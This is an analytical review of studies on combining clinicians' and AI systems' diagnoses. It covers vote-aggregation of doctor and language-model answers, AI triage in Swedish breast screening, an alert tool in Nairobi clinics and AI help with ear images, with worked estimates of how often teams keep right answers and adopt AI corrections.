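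In five of the seven studies the AI was simulated, so the researchers decided how often it was wrong. Only the spinal X-ray and colonoscopy studies used real systems, and the clinician-AI teams in those two studies made the largest gains over their better partner. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but Reverberi and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gain in the colonoscopy study. The system updated its diagnosis as the video played, and endoscopists treated a wavering output as a sign of doubt, a clue that a simulated AI with a fixed diagnosis doesn't give. This was justified, because the AI was correct in 91% of cases where it seemed very confident to them and 67% where it seemed very unsure. When they had disagreed with it at first, they switched to its answer 89% of the time in the very confident cases and 28% in the very unsure ones.

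The framework also assumes two possible answers. The ECG readers wrote their diagnoses in free text, so a reader and the AI could give different wrong answers. Overriding the AI would then fit the wording of Human Correction, because the AI was wrong, but the final answer would still be wrong. The subtraction behind Theorem 4 works with any number of possible answers, because it counts only whether each answer was right. However, it requires a known correct answer for every case, and it gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.

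A more basic limitation is that the theorems restate the goal. For a team that lets agreed answers stand, "Human Correction holds" and "the team beats the AI" are the same statement, as the subtraction shows. The conditions can help a hospital decide whether to look at overrides or at switches, but they don't identify which of a doctor's overrides are the bad ones. Campagner and colleagues recognise that the conditions may be hard to enforce directly. They suggest training clinicians on examples of the AI's errors and showing them how reliable it is on each case, but their seven studies did not test either suggestion.

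*Five Degrees of Separation* includes another concrete method, in which a second clinician settles disagreements. If the first clinician and the AI agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, the second clinician reads the case without seeing either answer, and that reading decides. If both partners and the second reader are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, r and s are both 0.8 and the team reaches 89.6%. Cabitza and colleagues simulated this method with the answers they had already collected and got 87% on the knee scans, 89% on the spinal X-rays and 85% across the endoscopy tasks, each higher than either partner alone. About a third of the knee scans would have needed the second reader.

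On the heart traces, the same method gave only 63%, below the AI's 70%. When only one partner was right about a trace, it was the clinician 32% of the time, so a second reader of similar skill would usually repeat the first one's mistake. The method also changes the comparison by adding a second clinician to the team. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that existing formal work mostly covers one human and one AI, and that with more members the result also depends on who acts first and how the team combines their answers.

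## Doctors' and language models' diagnoses combined by a rule

A second clinician who breaks ties without seeing the earlier answers doesn't have to decide how much to trust the AI. A formula can also break ties. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. They took diagnoses that doctors had already given for written cases, asked language models to diagnose the same cases, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. The doctors and models worked separately, so neither influenced the other's diagnoses.

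### How the formula works

The study used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students practise on written cases. The 40,762 answers came from 3,669 doctors, 59% of them residents, who are still in training. Each answer was a single diagnosis or a list with the most likely first. The five models, all well known in early 2024, were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. The researchers asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses.

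Before counting votes, the researchers had to determine which answers meant the same disease. They used SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms in which all the names for a condition share one code. Software standardized spelling, plurals and acronyms, then looked for an entry with exactly the same words. This worked for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a program trained on medical text picked the entry closest in meaning. When the researchers ran that program on the diagnoses they had already matched, it picked the same entry 99.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of its accuracy on the harder diagnoses, which had no exact match to check against.

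Each diagnosis then gets a score:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\text{rank}_j(d)}$$

A member's first choice gets that member's full weight, w, the second choice gets half of w, the third gets a third of w, and so on. The diagnosis with the highest total comes first in the combined list.

One of the cases, printed in an earlier version of the paper by Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues (2024), *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, is a 40-year-old woman with two weeks of worsening chest pain, a cough, breathlessness and fever. She is wheezing, her chest X-ray is normal, and her history mentions recent construction in Ohio. Suppose she has histoplasmosis, a lung infection that people catch from a fungus in disturbed soil, and that a doctor and two models give these invented answers:

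| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Histoplasmosis | Pneumonia | |
| Model A | Acute bronchitis | Histoplasmosis | Asthma |
| Model B | Pulmonary embolism | Asthma | Histoplasmosis |

With equal weights, histoplasmosis, the correct diagnosis, scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. Acute bronchitis and pulmonary embolism score 1 each, so histoplasmosis wins, although only one of the three members ranked it first.

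In the study, the weights were usually unequal. Each member started with a weight of 1 and, for each practice case it got right, gained the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of three, a member gained 2/3 if it alone was right and nothing if all three were. Most doctors had answered too few cases to get their own weight, so all doctors shared one. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with many different splits. Groups that mixed doctors and models generally beat single doctors and single models, even with equal weights.

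### Accuracy of doctors, models and mixed groups

A single doctor listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, and individual models listed it in their top five in 46% to 66%. Five doctors combined had it in their top five in 78% of cases, and the five models combined reached 72% in the 2024 version. When only the first choice counted, individual models ranged from 23% (Llama 2) to 49% (Claude 3 Opus), and combining all five gave 48%, no better than Claude alone.

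One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone. Even Llama 2, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors worked better than adding another doctor.

Zöller and colleagues also report how often each side found a diagnosis that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the four cells. All figures are percentages of cases.

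| Partners | Both listed it | Only the doctors | Only the model | Neither | Ideal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, best model | 41 | 10 | 25 | 24 | 76 |
| One doctor, weakest model | 31 | 20 | 15 | 34 | 66 |
| Five doctors, best model | 59 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 85 |

These figures flatter the models somewhat, because a doctor could stop after one diagnosis while each model had five attempts.

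The formula cannot add a diagnosis that nobody listed, so one doctor and the best model can reach at most 76%. The weights give a rough idea of how close they get. In a pair, each member gains weight only from cases the other missed, so the doctor's weight is about 0.4 (10/25) of the model's. Her first choice therefore ranks below the model's first two choices, which score 1 and 0.5, and above its third, which scores 0.33. If their lists don't overlap, the combined top five is the model's first four choices and the doctor's first.

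So the model gives up only its fifth guess. For Claude, the fourth and fifth guesses together were right in about 3% of cases. The doctor's first choice was right in about 7% of cases where the model's whole list was wrong. That would put the pair at 70% to 72%, about halfway between the model's 66% and the ceiling. (This is an estimate from the published miss rates, and the study does not report it.)

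By the same estimate, the retention rate r is about 0.7 and the adoption rate s is about 0.9. Their sum is 1.6, compared with 1.07 for the radiologists reading knee scans. The pair is Complementary, and closer to Ideal than most of the teams in which a clinician had to weigh the AI's advice. But its task is easier, because a list of five diagnoses has room for answers from both doctors and models. A doctor still has to decide which of the five to test or treat for.

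### Why a doctor adds more than another model

Doctors and models tended to find the same cases hard. One doctor and the best model both missed the diagnosis in 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. The mixed groups still did well because doctors and models gave different wrong answers on those hard cases.

SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders, and usually only one or a few of them are correct for a given patient. Doctors and models that are right therefore agree with each other, while those that are wrong may each give a different diagnosis. The right diagnosis can win with two votes even when three or four votes are wrong, if the wrong votes are spread over different diagnoses.

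This method fails when members make the same mistake. In the study, the models' first choices matched each other's more often than they matched the doctors', and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. Another model is therefore more likely than a doctor to repeat a mistake already made in the group. If model B in the Ohio example had also put acute bronchitis first, bronchitis would have scored 2 and histoplasmosis 1.83, and the two models would have outvoted the doctor, who had the right answer.

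The clinician should answer before she sees the model's list. If she reads it first and adopts its top diagnosis, the formula counts the same opinion twice. She should also write down her second and third possibilities, since a correct diagnosis in second place still gets half a vote. She doesn't have to judge whether the model is right until she sees the combined list.

### Yes-or-no questions

Mixed groups of doctors and language models are particularly beneficial for open-ended questions with many possible answers, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. On a yes-or-no question, by contrast, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

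*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer-diagnosis experiment, shows how much shared errors can limit the benefit of combining people's answers. People working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Taking majority votes over groups of their answers raised accuracy to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain. People who had AI help during the task made more varied errors and gained more from voting, so AI advice does not always make people's mistakes more alike.

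*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the second-reader method on a much larger scale, simulating it on ten sets of yes-or-no judgements with over 41,000 human decisions. Four sets were medical, two on skin lesions and two on colonoscopy, and the others included fake videos and hotel reviews. The method beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

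It achieved this mostly by siding with the AI more often:

| In a disagreement | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer right (s) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer right (r) | 80% | 47% |
| Sum of r and s | 1.14 | 1.18 |

The sum hardly changes, so the tie-breakers were little better at separating good AI answers from bad ones. They did better overall because the AI was right in more of the disagreements. In every 100 cases, the AI alone was right in 21 and the person alone in 13. On these averages, the tie-breakers settled about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, which is what the team would get by always taking the AI's answer. The 47% is another sign of shared error, because when the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person made the AI's mistake more often than not.

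The tie-breaker's skill matters a great deal. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better with a highly accurate tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about one point worse with a tie-breaker from their own group. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior doctors for this role, but a hospital would still often need to find a second reader, since disagreements arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

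Confidence can also help combine votes when there are only two possible answers. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2 saw two summaries of a study, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists. When a formula weighted each answer by its confidence, adding a human improved every group of models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped. The weighting worked because both the neuroscientists and the models tended to be more confident when they were right. A hospital would need to check whether this is true of its own doctors and software.

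### Written cases and newer models

The platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value and check that the text contains enough information to support the diagnosis. In a clinic, much of the difficulty is in knowing what to ask and which tests to order, and most patients have something more ordinary. Zöller and colleagues say that their selection may have left out both very rare and very common problems, and that the gains are probably an upper bound on what clinics could expect. They excluded cases with images. They also scored only the diagnosis, so missing a heart attack cost the same as missing a harmless rash, and nobody looked at what treatment would have followed. (Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the platform.)

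The groups were also simulated from answers that people had given individually. If a hospital sends the combined list to the doctor in charge as a recommendation, she can ignore it, and persuading her becomes a problem again. Trials in which doctors consult a model directly have this problem from the start.

The models are now more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest newer test, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), combined human and AI answers on a range of tasks. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, almost as large a share as the 10% for one doctor and the best model. But the combination was only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, at 69.3% compared with 68.9%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did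 not indicate when to use the human's answer instead.

Diagnostic systems have also improved a great deal. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of experts was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In the vignette study, the best model already gained least from adding doctors. A single doctor caught 38% of the diagnoses that the weakest model missed, but only 30% of those that the best one missed. If a newer model missed 10% of cases and a doctor still caught 30% of those, adding her could raise accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. She could still be worth including if those few patients were seriously ill, but the formula would give her a very small weight, and her correct answers would often rank below the model's wrong ones.

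## Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening and Nairobi clinics

When a formula combines the doctor's and the model's answers, both are doing the same job, but a clinic can instead give the AI a separate one. In Swedish breast screening, AI software performed triage by scoring each mammogram to determine whether one radiologist or two would read it. In primary care clinics in Nairobi, a language model served as a safety net, checking the notes during each visit and interrupting only when it found a serious problem. Researchers have tested both arrangements in randomized trials with real patients.

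### How a risk score set the number of readers

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with AI-supported screening, in which most mammograms had only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

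A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which helped fund the trial. Because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The full separation of roles that some researchers propose for radiology would go further, with AI handling some images alone.

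*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading than those in the standard group. Standard screening takes two readings per woman, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 readings per woman. Roughly 12% of the women in the AI group therefore had two readers, and 88% had one.

### More cancers found, with no more false alarms

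An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, and that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The difference in detection just missed statistical significance, but it grew in the full results.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Some grew quickly after the mammogram, and others were already there but the readers missed them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

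| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates reported by HealthDay (2026) come to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. It was too small to show that AI support was better on this measure, as Gommers and colleagues acknowledge. A difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), according to the medical reference service epocrates.

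That gain needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 64 or so would not have been found within two years under standard screening. Some would have been found at the next screening round, and finding them earlier is useful. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. Both kinds raise sensitivity. If the AI group had found only the 11 extra cancers that would otherwise have appeared between rounds, sensitivity would have risen by about 3 points instead of 6.7.

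The European panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group. Both facts favour earlier detection over overdiagnosis, but overdiagnosis would also produce small tumours that have not spread. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence, because fewer cancers should remain if the AI was finding them early.

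MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot directly show whether the team beat both partners, but Norwegian data provide some indirect evidence. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared an AI system with radiologists on a sample that included 1,254 cancers. When set to raise as few false alarms as the first radiologist, the AI found 68.3% of the cancers, compared with the radiologist's 68.6%. The full Norwegian screening, with two readers, had found 76%. If the AI in Sweden was about as good as the Norwegian one, the MASAI team did much better than both its AI and two unaided radiologists, which would make it Complementary.

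### A cancer with a low score

The obvious danger in this arrangement is that only one radiologist will see a cancer that the AI scores from 1 to 9. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, the version MASAI used scored 87.1% of the cancers found at screening as 10, so about one in eight would have had a single reader. In the older Norwegian sample, 69 of 949 cancers found at screening had scores below 10, and for 21 of the 69, only one of the two radiologists had seen anything suspicious. With a single reader, about half of those 21 would have gone to the radiologist who missed them. This loss of about 1% of the cancers found is small next to MASAI's 29% gain.

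The loss could be larger if a low score makes the remaining radiologist less careful. If the Norwegian shares hold in Sweden, radiologists will find a cancer in about one in 20 mammograms with a score of 10, but in only one in every 1,000 to 2,000 with lower scores. The single reader has to give full attention to a very long run of normal images that the software has already rated as lower risk, with no colleague to catch what they miss. MASAI's overall results suggest that its radiologists managed this well enough, but do not show whether radiologists would stay as careful after years of this work outside a trial.

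The AI can also be right without changing the outcome. In the two Norwegian studies, 40% to 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, even though two radiologists had cleared the mammogram. In MASAI, interval cancers fell by only 12%. Radiologists could not recall every woman with a score of 10, because about 19 in 20 would have no cancer that screening could confirm. They needed to see something on the image, and in some of these cases there may have been little to see. A better score may not help much with these women. The newer version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score did not rise.

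Other screening programmes have kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Because two people read every mammogram, they can still catch a cancer that the AI scores too low, but this gives up the saving in radiologists' time that made MASAI attractive.

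### A safety net in Nairobi

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 4-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. An AI alert in a yellow box on her computer flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. The AI drew attention to a heart rate that Njeri had passed over, and she did the examination that explained it. The AI had not diagnosed the defect and could not have heard the murmur.

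Njeri's clinic belongs to Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers see most of the patients. They train for three years, then complete a one-year internship, and usually work without a doctor to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

In the first version, officers had to press a button to get the AI's advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, but warns that overconfident clinicians will not ask for help when they need it. Officers who did ask often ignored the answer. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits in which officers had pressed the button. The reviewers found a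 safety concern in 547 of the officers' original notes, or 37%, and harmful advice in 115 of the AI's responses, or 8%. The officers then fixed the problem at least partly in 118 cases and left it in place in 420, although the AI had given helpful guidance in 362 of those 420.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers also followed 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Taken at face value, these figures give a retention rate r of 0.42 and an adoption rate s of 0.22. Their sum is 0.64, well below the 1 that officers would have got by never reading the advice. This estimate is probably too harsh. When the researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. If the officer then keeps that treatment, both partners were wrong, so the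 case is false confirmation rather than the loss of a right answer.

The reviewers found a safety concern in about 500 of the final notes, compared with 547 before the officers saw any advice. The officers' notes were only slightly safer with the tool, and far less safe than its advice, which fits the Conflict scenario. The comparison between notes and advice is rough, because the reviewers looked for any safety concern in the notes but only for active harm in the advice. The AI also depended on the officer to examine the patient.

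### How the alerts work

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the software, which Penda introduced in January 2025. Whenever the officer finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software automatically sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples for each alert level. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

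- Green means no concerns, and the officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can choose whether to read the advice.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A window pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can still keep her plan.

Small choices about timing and thresholds mattered. Penda first checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but too common to fix, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate, still trigger a red alert. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, officers waited in case an alert was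 coming.

The officer commits to an answer before the AI comments, but the AI reads what she wrote, so it does not form a separate opinion the way the Swedish software does from the image. Anything she failed to ask about or record is missing for both her and the AI.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave the new version to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. Of the officers, 57 used the tool and 49 worked without it. A panel of 108 doctors then used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool.

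After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The study reports one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided for every 14. Those figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

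When two doctors on the panel rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. This kind of noise would usually make a difference between the groups harder to detect, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the result. A more serious worry is that the panel saw only the notes. The tool prompted officers to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer than the other group's, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping.

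OpenAI has an interest in these results. It paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors on the panel. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. The blinding and random assignment offer some protection against bias, but an independent trial was still worth having.

### How officers' responses changed

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called "left in red". For comparison, the software ran silently for officers without the tool and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Some officers were not seeing them because the system was slow when many people used it at once, and others saw them but did not act on them.

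Penda sped up the software and began a campaign to get officers to respond. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and every officer received her own left-in-red rate and rank among her peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13%.

The officers also triggered fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning from the alerts. That seems plausible, although they may partly have learned to write notes that the software would not flag. It is unknown whether they would keep their skills without the tool. The officers who had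 ignored the most alerts improved less, and got worse again towards the end.

Answering alerts takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the software ran many checks. Some officers complained of too many alerts or of advice that kept changing as they typed. One repeatedly got red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep pills down.

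### No clear benefit to patients

Better notes did not lead to a measurable improvement in patients' health. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in a follow-up call about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effort to measure patient outcomes, a trial run in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of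 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the raw numbers, since slightly more patients in the AI group had a failure. The adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 of the AI group's patients and only 401 of the control group's. But the result is weak evidence of a benefit, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance.

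The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely, but they are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

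As in the earlier study, doctors who reviewed the notes rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher. But the trial found no clear difference on most specific measures, such as whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognized malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the one for blood pressure included about 2,800 in each group. This strengthens the suspicion that the ratings were higher partly because the notes were better written. The tool cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

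The trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. OpenAI had, however, given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Ignored alerts and missing alerts

In the trial, six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The adoption rate s for these alerts was therefore about 0.2 counting only full compliance, or about 0.8 including partial compliance. The reviewers took the stricter view, judging the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, including at least 484 in which she had followed the advice at least partly. An officer who makes one of the suggested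 changes and dismisses the window can still leave the patient at risk. Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, the trial added no new incentives to follow the alerts, which may help explain why a tool that gave mostly good advice had so little visible effect.

Patients can die when clinicians miss or ignore an alert. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts, recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died, and nobody knows whether the officer saw the alerts, because the display was unreliable at the time and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate also died. The software, running in the background, had raised red alerts that no one could see. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths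 potentially preventable.

Errors the tool does not flag are harder to guard against because the officer sees a green tick. The table gives the percentage of visits with an error, based on the panel's ratings, by the last colour the software assigned to that part of the record.

| Last colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5 | 33.6 | 30.7 |
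| Yellow | 35.3 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| Red | 46.2 | 68.1 | 29.4 |

The colours gave the officer information about diagnosis and treatment, but none about the choice of tests. By the panel's assessment, a green tick still left a one-in-five chance of a diagnostic error and a one-in-three chance of a treatment error.

Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group, and in three of them the tool had failed to suggest anything safer. In one, an officer prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. In another, a child was wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, and in the third, the officer overlooked a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. Penda's left-in-red rate would have missed all three, since it counts only problems that the software has flagged. To find the others, a clinic also has to review a sample of green visits.

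## Ear and skin images: which corrections clinicians accept

The clinical officers in Nairobi left much of the AI's good advice unused. In a 2026 study, by contrast, thirteen ear doctors in Seoul usually accepted an AI program's answer when it contradicted their own. Their accuracy rose by 26 percentage points but remained about five points below the program's.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 photographs of eardrums to three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents. For the main question, the doctors chose between chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. They first answered alone. Three months later they saw the same photographs in a new order, with the AI's answer but no confidence rating,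 heat map or explanation. They had a minute for each image, but the median reading took three seconds in both rounds.

### Accepted and rejected corrections

Across 1,300 readings, the doctors alone were right 64.1% of the time, the AI 95.0%, and the doctors with the AI's help 90.1%. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these, and their final diagnosis was then right 95.9% of the time. In the other 104, they rejected it and were right only 31.7% of the time.

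These counts put the retention rate r between 0.68 and 0.72 and the adoption rate s at about 0.85. We can only give a range for r because there were three possible answers, so a doctor who rejected the AI's answer and ended up right may have started with the right answer or switched to it from a wrong one. The sum of r and s is above 1.5, so these doctors were much better at telling good advice from bad than the radiologists reading knee scans. The team still falls under Conflict, because the AI alone was more accurate. If the doctors had handled every disagreement correctly, the team's accuracy would have been about 98%.

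Most of the 95.9% comes from the AI's accuracy rather than the doctors' judgement. The AI was right in about 445 of the 499 disagreements, so a doctor who accepted every correction without looking would have been right 89% of the time. The doctors in the study were right in 412, or 83%. Rejecting the AI's answer made them right 33 times, but they also rejected between 64 and 69 correct answers. To match the AI on these cases, they would have had to reject only 33 of its correct answers, about 7%, instead of the roughly 15% they did reject.

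The doctors also looked for four other conditions, and on some of these a group with the AI's help did slightly better than either the group or the AI alone. Senior residents alone were right about attic retraction, where the upper part of the eardrum is drawn inwards, in 96.6% of readings. The AI alone was right in 98.0%, and the residents with its help in 99.0%. That would count as Complementary, but the AI was wrong on only two images, so the residents' small lead over it could easily be chance.

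### Right answers lost after agreement

With the AI's help, the doctors corrected 384 errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI suggested the same correct diagnosis the doctor had made three months earlier, but the doctor chose a different one this time.

Yi and colleagues think, probably correctly, that this was ordinary inconsistency between two readings rather than an effect of the AI. Doctors working with the AI got 64 fewer readings right than the AI alone, and roughly half of that shortfall comes from cases where doctor and AI had agreed at first. If the doctors had seen the AI's answer straight after giving their own, they might have kept more of those initial answers and come closer to the AI's accuracy.

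Inconsistency can also turn wrong answers into right ones, so some of the 384 corrections might have happened without AI. The residents had three more months of training by the second round, and nobody read the images with AI first or twice without it. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole 26-point gain, but the true effect of the AI could be several points smaller.

I have more doubts about the answer key.

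Two otologists labelled all the images used to train and test the AI, and the researchers discarded any image they disagreed on. No scan or operation confirmed the labels. The AI's 95% therefore partly measures how well it learned those two doctors' habits. The professors alone matched the labels only 79% of the time, which is surprisingly low for experts looking at images that two colleagues had agreed on. Some of their "wrong" rejections of the AI may just mean that their threshold for diagnosing disease differs from the otologists'. In most of the study's errors, a doctor diagnosed one of the two main diseases in an image labelled as showing neither.

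### Professors and residents

The professors were the most accurate group without AI, but the senior residents were the most accurate with it. The ranges for r and s in the table come from the published counts for each group.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's correction | 50 of 76 | 157 of 187 | 188 of 236 |
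| Right after accepting | 48 of 50 | 152 of 157 | 179 of 188 |
| Right after rejecting | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |
| Retention rate r | 0.85–0.92 | 0.65–0.88 | 0.40–0.62 |
| Adoption rate s | 0.77–0.79 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.82–0.84 |

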